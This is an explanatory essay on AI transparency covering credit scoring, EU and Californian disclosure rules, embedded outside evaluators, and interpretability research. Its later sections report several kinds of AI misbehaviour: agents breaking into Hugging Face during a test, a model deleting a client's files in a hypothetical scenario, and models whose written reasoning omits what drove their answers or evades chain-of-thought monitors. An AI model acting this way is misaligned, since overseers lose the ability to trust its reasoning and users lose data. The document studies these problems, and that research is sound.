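Her first argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use it in place of the model. If an explanation method agrees with the model nine times out of ten, one applicant in ten gets an explanation of a decision the model did not make, and no applicant can tell whether theirs is one of these.

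Her second argument is that the complicated model is often unnecessary. For tables of meaningful features, such as credit or criminal records, Rudin finds that complex and simple models usually perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data properly. She reasons that many different models usually fit a given set of data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Companies don't look for it partly because finding it can take a lot of computation and expertise, and partly because they can sell a secret formula more easily than one that fits on a card.

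Rudin adds that people can notice a typing error in a short calculation, and that a judge who knows what is in a score can take account of what is missing from it. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be.

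Some evidence comes from lending. In 2018, the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which teams had to build a black box from real loan data and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. In a 2019 article about the contest, she and Joanna Radin reported that the best neural networks and the interpretable models differed in accuracy by less than 1 per cent, within the margin of error. The two-feature model that matched COMPAS in Florida also supports her view.

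These results do not guarantee that a simple model will do as well on another problem. Epic's second sepsis model was more complex than its first and performed better, although hospitals had also adjusted it to their own patients. Small differences in accuracy also matter when a model scores millions of people. The invented lender's formula wrongly refused 20 per cent of the borrowers who repaid. If a neural network reduced that to 19 per cent, 10,000 more people in every million reliable borrowers would get a loan. They might well prefer the loan to an explanation for being refused, and Alex John London's argument for proven performance in medicine would support using the network.

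Rudin can reply that a one-point gain measured on old records may not hold for new applicants, and that developers who can read their model find data errors that reduce accuracy more than the model's simplicity does. The first claim can be tested in each case, and her milder rule would produce the figures needed to do so. The rule therefore makes sense even to someone who doubts that simple models are usually the better choice.

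SCHUFA is well placed to compare the accuracy of its old score, which used many criteria, with that of its new one, which uses twelve, because it has payment records for both. But its introduction to the new score does not include an accuracy figure. The company writes that its previous scores dated from 2016 and that the new one accounts for changes since then, such as more very small loans and more use of comparison websites. Without error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the move to twelve criteria left lenders or borrowers worse off.

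People also don't always understand why an interpretable model behaves as it does, as Amsterdam found when the bias of Smart Check reversed.

### Scores that people cannot recalculate

On September 30, 2026, the public broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA also supplies companies with credit information that is not part of the new score. According to Hesse's summary, SCHUFA has offered financial institutions a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025, and they request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get data from a pool of 40 criteria. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) reports that the mortgage score uses different features and weights, and that SCHUFA plans more specialised models. According to the same article, the pool includes the number of a person's loans and the size of their credit and leasing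 obligations.

SCHUFA denied breaking a promise, saying it had never announced that it would offer only one score. The new score is to replace six industry scores, including those for banks, telecommunications and retail, by the end of 2028. The consumer federation and AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, objected that people cannot follow the additional ratings in the same way as the new score.

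SCHUFA's reply is hard to reconcile with its advertising claim that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time, so that people can talk to their bank adviser "on an equal footing". This is not true for a mortgage applicant whose adviser is looking at the mortgage score. If companies have until the end of 2028 to switch, some may also still be using the old industry scores. The October rulings therefore still give people who lose a contract because of an old or specialised score a way to find out how SCHUFA weighed their data.

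IT Finanzmagazin defends the banks' demand for such information, but not how SCHUFA meets it. A bank would be doing its job badly if it assessed a €500,000 mortgage the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. That is a good reason to have a second score, but not to keep it secret. SCHUFA could publish the points for mortgages, as it did for its standard score.

So far, the 300 requests a week amount to fewer than one in 5,000 of the inquiries SCHUFA receives. But a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever apply for. Lenders need not rely on a SCHUFA score alone, either for mortgages or for smaller loans. Regional banks also use their own factors, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung. A study summarised by idw, a German science news service, found that a recorded payment default influences lending decisions more than the credit score does.

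The published score is still useful for finding mistakes, because a wrongly recorded default can hurt a borrower whichever score the lender uses. In the same study, SCHUFA said 31 per cent of the individual queries it received in 2023 were about negative entries, and 15 per cent of those complaints were justified and led to corrections.

The table is less useful as a source of advice. The woman with 634 points might wait until June to reach 707 and then apply for a mortgage. If the bank uses the mortgage score, she cannot tell whether waiting helped or whether she should have done something else. CK had a similar problem with the very good score that D&B sent her. Even if the bank uses the standard score, the table does not show how many points it requires.

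German law may close part of this gap. Since November 20, 2026, a new section of the Federal Data Protection Act has required SCHUFA to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026). The law implementing the Consumer Credit Directive introduced this section. In June, vzbv asked whether the new rules would reliably cover every external credit score. If they cover the mortgage score, the woman could learn its main factors before she applies, but she would still need the bank to tell her which score it will use.

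## What makers of general-purpose models must tell regulators, customers and the public

European law divides information about general-purpose AI models among several audiences, whereas SCHUFA gives everyone the same table of points. Sometimes one authority gets an exact figure where another gets only a range. These models can do many tasks, such as writing text and computer code, and other companies build products on them. A bank might use one for a chatbot that answers questions about loans. The bank would be the developer's customer, and the people asking about loans might not know whose model the chatbot uses.

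### Article 53 and its annexes

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives developers of general-purpose models four duties under the AI Act:

- Write technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and give it on request to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, or to national authorities.
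- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and to comply with the Act themselves.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation for the authorities. As reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, it includes where the training data came from, how the developer looked for biases in the data, and how much computing power and energy the developer used. Annex XII sets the minimum for companies building on the model. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU data-protection and AI law, Annex XII includes acceptable uses, the architecture and the number of parameters (the weights and other learned numbers), but not computing power or energy.

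Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if they publish its weights and describe its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

None of these duties gives affected people an explanation of a decision. For that they need the GDPR or Article 86.

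### The Model Documentation Form

In July 2025, independent experts completed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a form that shows who may receive each item.

Take an invented developer whose model has 73 billion parameters. It trained the model for 70 days on 34 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using 1.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Some of the items would reach the three audiences as follows:

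| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 73 billion | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion | Technical |
| Amount of training data | 34 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens | No | Technical |
| Computation used in training | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ operations | No | Technical |
| Training time | 70 days | 1 to 3 months | No | Technical |
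| General types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Technical |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No | Technical |
| Reasons for the main training choices | Yes | Yes | No | Technical |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Functional |
| Longest input the model accepts | Yes | No | Yes | Functional |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes | None of the three |

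The extra digits can show whether a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The AI Office can see that this model exceeded it. A national authority that reads only "10²⁵" cannot tell, but classifying models is the AI Office's job.

Developers must give customers their part of the information without being asked. Customers can also ask for anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. The authorities get their part only if the AI Office requests it, states the legal basis and purpose of the request, and asks only for what is strictly necessary. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential.

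Most of the items are technical, but they disclose much less than the invented lender's formula did. The completed form gives the number of weights but not their values, so nobody could calculate a model's answer from it. The recommended descriptions are also short, at 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and about 3,000 in total.

The biggest gap is in functional transparency, because the form has no field for how well the model performs, although Article 53 includes evaluation results in the documentation. A separate chapter of the code covers evaluations of models with systemic risk. To learn how often a chatbot built on any other model will misstate an interest rate, a bank has to ask the developer or run its own test, as hospitals had to with the sepsis alarm. The form cannot provide causal transparency, because it describes a model and not any particular answer.

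The public has no right to see the form, though the code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of it. The public does get the training-data summary, which follows the AI Office's template. It divides the data into categories such as public datasets, private datasets from other companies, material collected from the web, users' data and synthetic data, and lists the web domains that supplied the most material. A novelist could learn from it that the developer had copied text from a particular site, but not whether her book was included.

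### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers that didn't sign must still comply with Article 53 and show in some other way that they do.

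The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models only since August 2026, and it must wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

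### California's law and the system cards

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, supported languages and types of output. Developers above that revenue threshold must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

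Under SB 53, Californians can read a report on a model's dangers, but the law does not require developers to disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. Another California law, AB 2013, covers training data. SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it. European officials can learn how a developer built its model from a form, but the form contains no performance figures.

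Leading developers were already publishing "system cards" with their new models. These documents developed from the model card but are much longer, and they typically report benchmark scores, tests for dangerous abilities, examples of bad behaviour and the safeguards in place. Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report covers capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and the level of risk for each type of threat. It also includes an unreleased model's score on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, which was 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for an earlier model.

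### What companies tell the public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about general-purpose models, which its researchers call foundation models. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use and effects after release.

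The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, but only seven did. The researchers wrote reports on another six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, using information they found with help from an AI agent.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

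IBM scored highest in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, those two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps they took to reduce those risks.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and scored only 14 to 32. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for about half of the fall. The researchers also replaced many of the indicators and made some stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not, even though its overall score was one of the highest.

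The index also confirms that companies publish more about performance and risk than about how their models work and what data they use. Most disclosed the results of extensive tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much a good score depends on the model having already seen the answers.

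Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies scored no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) have signed the European code, which commits them to giving the AI Office an exact parameter count on request, and their customers at least a range.

Business customers seem to get developers to disclose more even when no law requires it. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources used to build their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish their models' weights but averaged only 30, so publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. This is a weakness in the Act's open-source exemption. Anyone can run and test a model whose weights are public, but without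 documentation they may have no way to find out how the developer selected its data.

A high score means that a company disclosed a lot, not that its disclosures are true or its model is safe. Checking those disclosures requires access to the evidence behind them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses dangers that arise during training or while a company uses a model internally. The paper's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that evaluators could not have caught this by examining a finished model.

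In October, Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI. Six METR staff received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove sensitive information.

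OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of them:

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
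| Goodfire | The inside of models, to monitor and debug their training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | It has six weeks and cannot publish results on unreleased models |

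OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce is not taking payment for the pilot.

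In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is valuable but falls short of the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since the work's main audience is the developer, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

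### Who decides what becomes visible

Busuioc et al. distinguish two kinds of transparency. In the first, outsiders see the documents or data for themselves. In the second, an organisation describes them without releasing them, so it controls what outsiders learn, and they can't check the account. Busuioc et al. criticised a draft of the AI Act for relying on the second kind and for limiting even that to selected audiences bound by secrecy.

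This criticism applies well to the Model Documentation Form, because developers write the descriptions themselves and the public has no right to see them. The AI Office, however, can also evaluate a model itself and demand access to it if the documents are not enough.

Evaluators with access inside a company can test the criticism more rigorously, because they can compare what the company publishes with what it knows. METR was able to do this with Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly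 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Readers could not have reached that conclusion from the public report alone. METR had already disagreed with Anthropic publicly in May, when it wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026).

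METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published report. METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

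So the criticism by Busuioc and her colleagues holds, but in a weaker form. Anthropic no longer writes the only account of its research, but it decides how much proof readers get. OpenAI has more control over what its assessors examine, which may matter more, because evaluators can report that a company removed something but not a problem in a training run they never saw. Both companies also chose their evaluators and entered these arrangements voluntarily, so either could decline to renew one after a damaging report. A developer can't opt out of the AI Office's powers.

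### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some safety information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR quotes another reason for removing its evidence, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a method that speeds it up could increase the danger METR was there to assess.

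Confidentiality can also lead developers to tell regulators more. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that under EU law, regulators must keep information confidential, and organisations are expected to be forthright with them in return. A developer that feared leaks would have more reason to write vague documents or contest every request. Some information is also of little use to most people. For example, knowing how many parameters a bank's chatbot has doesn't help someone who was refused a loan.

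These arguments are strongest for training methods and for tests that could teach people how to do harm, and much weaker for what developers already tell their customers. If every bank that builds on a model can learn that the model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters and roughly what kinds of data it was trained on, competitors can probably find out too, so publishing this would put the developer at little further disadvantage.

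Developers also have a less respectable reason to keep their data secret, which is the risk of copyright suits. Authors and publishers have already sued them, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one case. A detailed list of sources would make such claims easier to bring, but copyright holders could legitimately use it for that purpose.

Readers of a redacted report cannot judge whether the company had good reason to remove sections. Someone independent would have to read the full version to judge that. OpenAI has agreed that Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare the full and redacted versions, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company being assessed. A regulator bound to secrecy could make the same comparison without that conflict of interest.

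## A language model's stated reasons and its actual computation

The form that a developer fills in for the AI Office cannot explain a particular answer, but anyone can ask a language model to explain one it has given. Nobody could do that with COMPAS or the sepsis alarm. The reply looks like causal transparency because it concerns one output, uses everyday language and takes almost no effort to get. Researchers can sometimes check such a reply against the computation inside the model. In 2025, a group at Anthropic did this for a simple sum and found that the model's explanation did not match its computation.

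### How to trace a computation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between the words of the prompt and the model's answer. Shapley attributions in credit letters divide responsibility among the inputs only, whereas an attribution graph also includes those intermediate steps. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), explains how to build one.

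A language model splits text into tokens and predicts the next one by passing information through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between token positions, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each position. Examining the neurons one by one reveals little about the computation, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

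The researchers therefore first build a replacement model that is easier to read. They train a second network to imitate the blocks of neurons using its own units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called internal features, whereas the features of a credit model are input variables. Many internal features correspond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 6, and researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them most. The replacement model for Haiku had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

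Training the replacement means minimising

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

The first sum runs over the layers, where y is the output of the original block of neurons and ŷ is the imitation. The second runs over the internal features, where a is how active a feature is and ‖W‖ is the size of its outgoing weights. The function tanh starts at zero and levels off at one, so the second sum roughly counts the internal features in use. The researchers choose c and λ. A larger λ makes the replacement simpler and less accurate.

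The replacement model never matches the original exactly. For a smaller research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token only about half the time. In the second step, the researchers correct for this on the one prompt under study by adding "error nodes", which supply whatever the replacement got wrong, and by copying the original model's attention unchanged. The outputs then agree exactly, but only because of these corrections, so the agreement isn't evidence that both models reach the answer in the same way.

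The strength of a link from one internal feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between them. Because the attention is fixed, the links into a feature add up, as the points did in the invented lender's formula, and the researchers can trace the answer back step by step.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the fourth step is pruning. Let A be a table showing what share of each node's input comes directly from each other node. Then A² covers routes of two links, A³ covers routes of three, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … gives each node's total influence on every other node. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and links with little influence on the answer. This typically eliminates nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. They then group similar internal features by hand.

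The result is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening in that model. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku correctly completed it with "Austin". The graph showed one route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", which would not be expected if it had only memorised the pair "Dallas, Austin".

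### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The graph shows several parallel routes in two main groups.

One group of internal features estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activate another that stands for a sum near 92. The other group works out the last digit exactly. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate one that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5". Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

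Interventions support this account. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise against reading too much into the exact digits.

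Haiku also used the table entry for 6 and 9 to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, though the text contained no sum. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contains no sign of it. The researchers also traced the answer within this longer conversation and found the same internal features active, so Haiku had not switched to the school method.

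Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and to do them through a separate adjustment of its weights, and nothing makes the explanation match the method. There is no evidence that Haiku had access to its own method and concealed it, so it would be wrong to call the explanation a lie.

The explanation is also correct as arithmetic. A pupil can use it to check that 36 + 59 is 95, and would learn nothing useful from "near 92 and ends in 5". The explanation fails only as a causal account, because Haiku doesn't carry digits when it adds. An engineer who believed it and wanted to know why Haiku got another sum wrong would look for a fault in the carrying.

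A model's explanation sometimes matches its computation. In another test, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on her right side, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Internal features for preeclampsia were active before Haiku had written the word. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor who read only the explanation would have learned the main reason for the suggestion, but could not have known from the text that this explanation was more accurate than the one Haiku gave for the sum.

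### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even in those they described only a small part of what the model was doing. A trained reader can find the main mechanism in a good graph within ten minutes, but usually needs an hour or two to understand the overall picture.

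Many of the failures have known causes. One is that the method takes the model's attention as given. Haiku picked "(B) 1945" when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model had singled out 1945, because that step depended on attention. Error nodes can also hide the interesting part of the computation. The graph normally includes only active features, so it can also miss features that matter because something has switched them off.

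The replacement model itself may also misrepresent the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, tests this kind of replacement on a toy model whose true workings are known. The replacement gave the right outputs but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of direct links. The penalty that keeps the number of active internal features low encourages this, because a shortcut needs fewer of them. In the Dallas example, such a graph would have linked Dallas directly to Austin and left out Texas. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in one of their graphs. Internal features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other over several layers, but the graph showed this as a single early step.

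Interventions are the best protection against this. The California swap would have had no effect if Texas played no part in the answer. But they test only the links that researchers think to test. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit using their method would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing suspicious would be only weak reassurance.

### Reasoning written before the answer

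Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because a model predicts each new token from all the text so far, these written steps can affect the answer, unlike an explanation Haiku gives afterwards of how it did a sum. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading AI companies and research groups saw this as an opportunity for safety, because on hard enough problems a model needs the text as working memory, and people can read it. They had less confidence in reasoning that ordinary models produce only because a prompt asks for it.

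A model's written steps can leave out what determined its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine directly. The graph showed that it worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. It then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku changed its steps to reach that one. In an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, Haiku got 8 for the root whatever answer they suggested.

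Most researchers cannot graph the computation of the model they are studying, so they test its written reasoning using only inputs and outputs. For example, suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again with an added hint that favours one wrong option. If it switches to that option on 50 questions, the hint probably caused most of the switches. If its reasoning mentions the hint in only 15 of those cases, the other 35 explanations probably omit the cause of the switch.

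Another method is to alter the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys earlier tests, describes one in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt a crucial step, it was probably not relying on that step.

Both methods interfere with the model's ordinary work. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoided this by asking plain questions and looking for contradictions. For example, a model may answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. The real cause may be a bias towards "yes" that neither argument mentions. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* reports that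 an earlier study found a similar advantage for three such models, although that study used only hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user.

A failed test shows that a particular explanation left something out, but a passed test is harder to interpret because it covers only the causes that the researchers planted or could recognise. An explanation of an ordinary answer might still omit a cause that nobody has thought of.

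### From faithfulness to monitoring

A model's stated reasoning can be incomplete and still serve many safety purposes, as long as it contains enough for a reader to notice that something is wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The reader of this reasoning is often another AI system, because agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) write far more than people can check.

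In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the bad cases and clears 90 per cent of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every case, good or bad, scores 1 × 0 = 0. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's reasoning can do far better than those that see only its actions and outputs.

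A model's written reasoning can be faithful and still score badly. The model might use every step it writes but omit the one that would have alerted the monitor. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that this varies sharply between model families.

The outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, even when told to control it, and took this as good news for monitoring. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. AISI's summary at the time was that existing techniques largely worked but could degrade in more than twenty ways. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties monitoring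 depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of those properties is that models need to write things down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling the contents of their reasoning when AISI instructed them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

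In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured the same two abilities, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains, to find out what changes them. The first improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes to its architecture. The second can increase when developers train a model by rewarding success or train it on text from other models. OpenAI had found in March that control fell with further training, but that reassuring trend may not continue. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

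If they are right, this is awkward for developers, who want initial training to improve text prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. OpenAI already acknowledges in its system card for Astra that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes the card, finds no promising replacement for reading the reasoning.

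This doesn't mean that Astra conceals its reasons, just as a student who does a sum in her head isn't hiding anything. But if she writes down only the answer, the page is poor evidence of how she got it, and the same is now true of a model's output on harder problems than before.

There is some evidence that developers can push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information,

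I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | R) is what remains of it after someone has read the reasoning R. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that settles the matter is worth the whole bit, and reasoning that would fit either answer is worth nothing. The extra training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had degraded.

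This makes the text a better guide to what the model will do, which is most of what a monitor needs, but not necessarily a better account of why the model does it. Haiku's steps in the cosine problem predicted its final answer perfectly but omitted the suggestion that produced them.

### Replaying an incident with one fact changed

*Loss of Oversight* distinguishes three tasks: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. Investigators usually have a record of what the agent did and wrote. If the agent's written reasons may be incomplete, investigators can test them by recreating the situation with one fact changed and checking whether the agent behaves differently. An expert could use the same procedure to find out how a missed payment affected an applicant's score, but here it is applied to a whole sequence of actions.

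Suppose a company's agent was told to tidy a shared folder and deleted a client's files. In its reasoning it wrote that they were duplicates. The investigators restore the folder, the instructions and the same version of the model, and add a sentence stating that the files are the only copies. A single replay would prove little, because language models choose their words partly at random and the agent may act differently each time. So they run each version 100 times:

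| Version | Runs in which the agent deletes the files | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 40 of 100 | The incident was no freak event |
| "Only copies" added, first possible result | 10 of 100 | The stated reason mattered |
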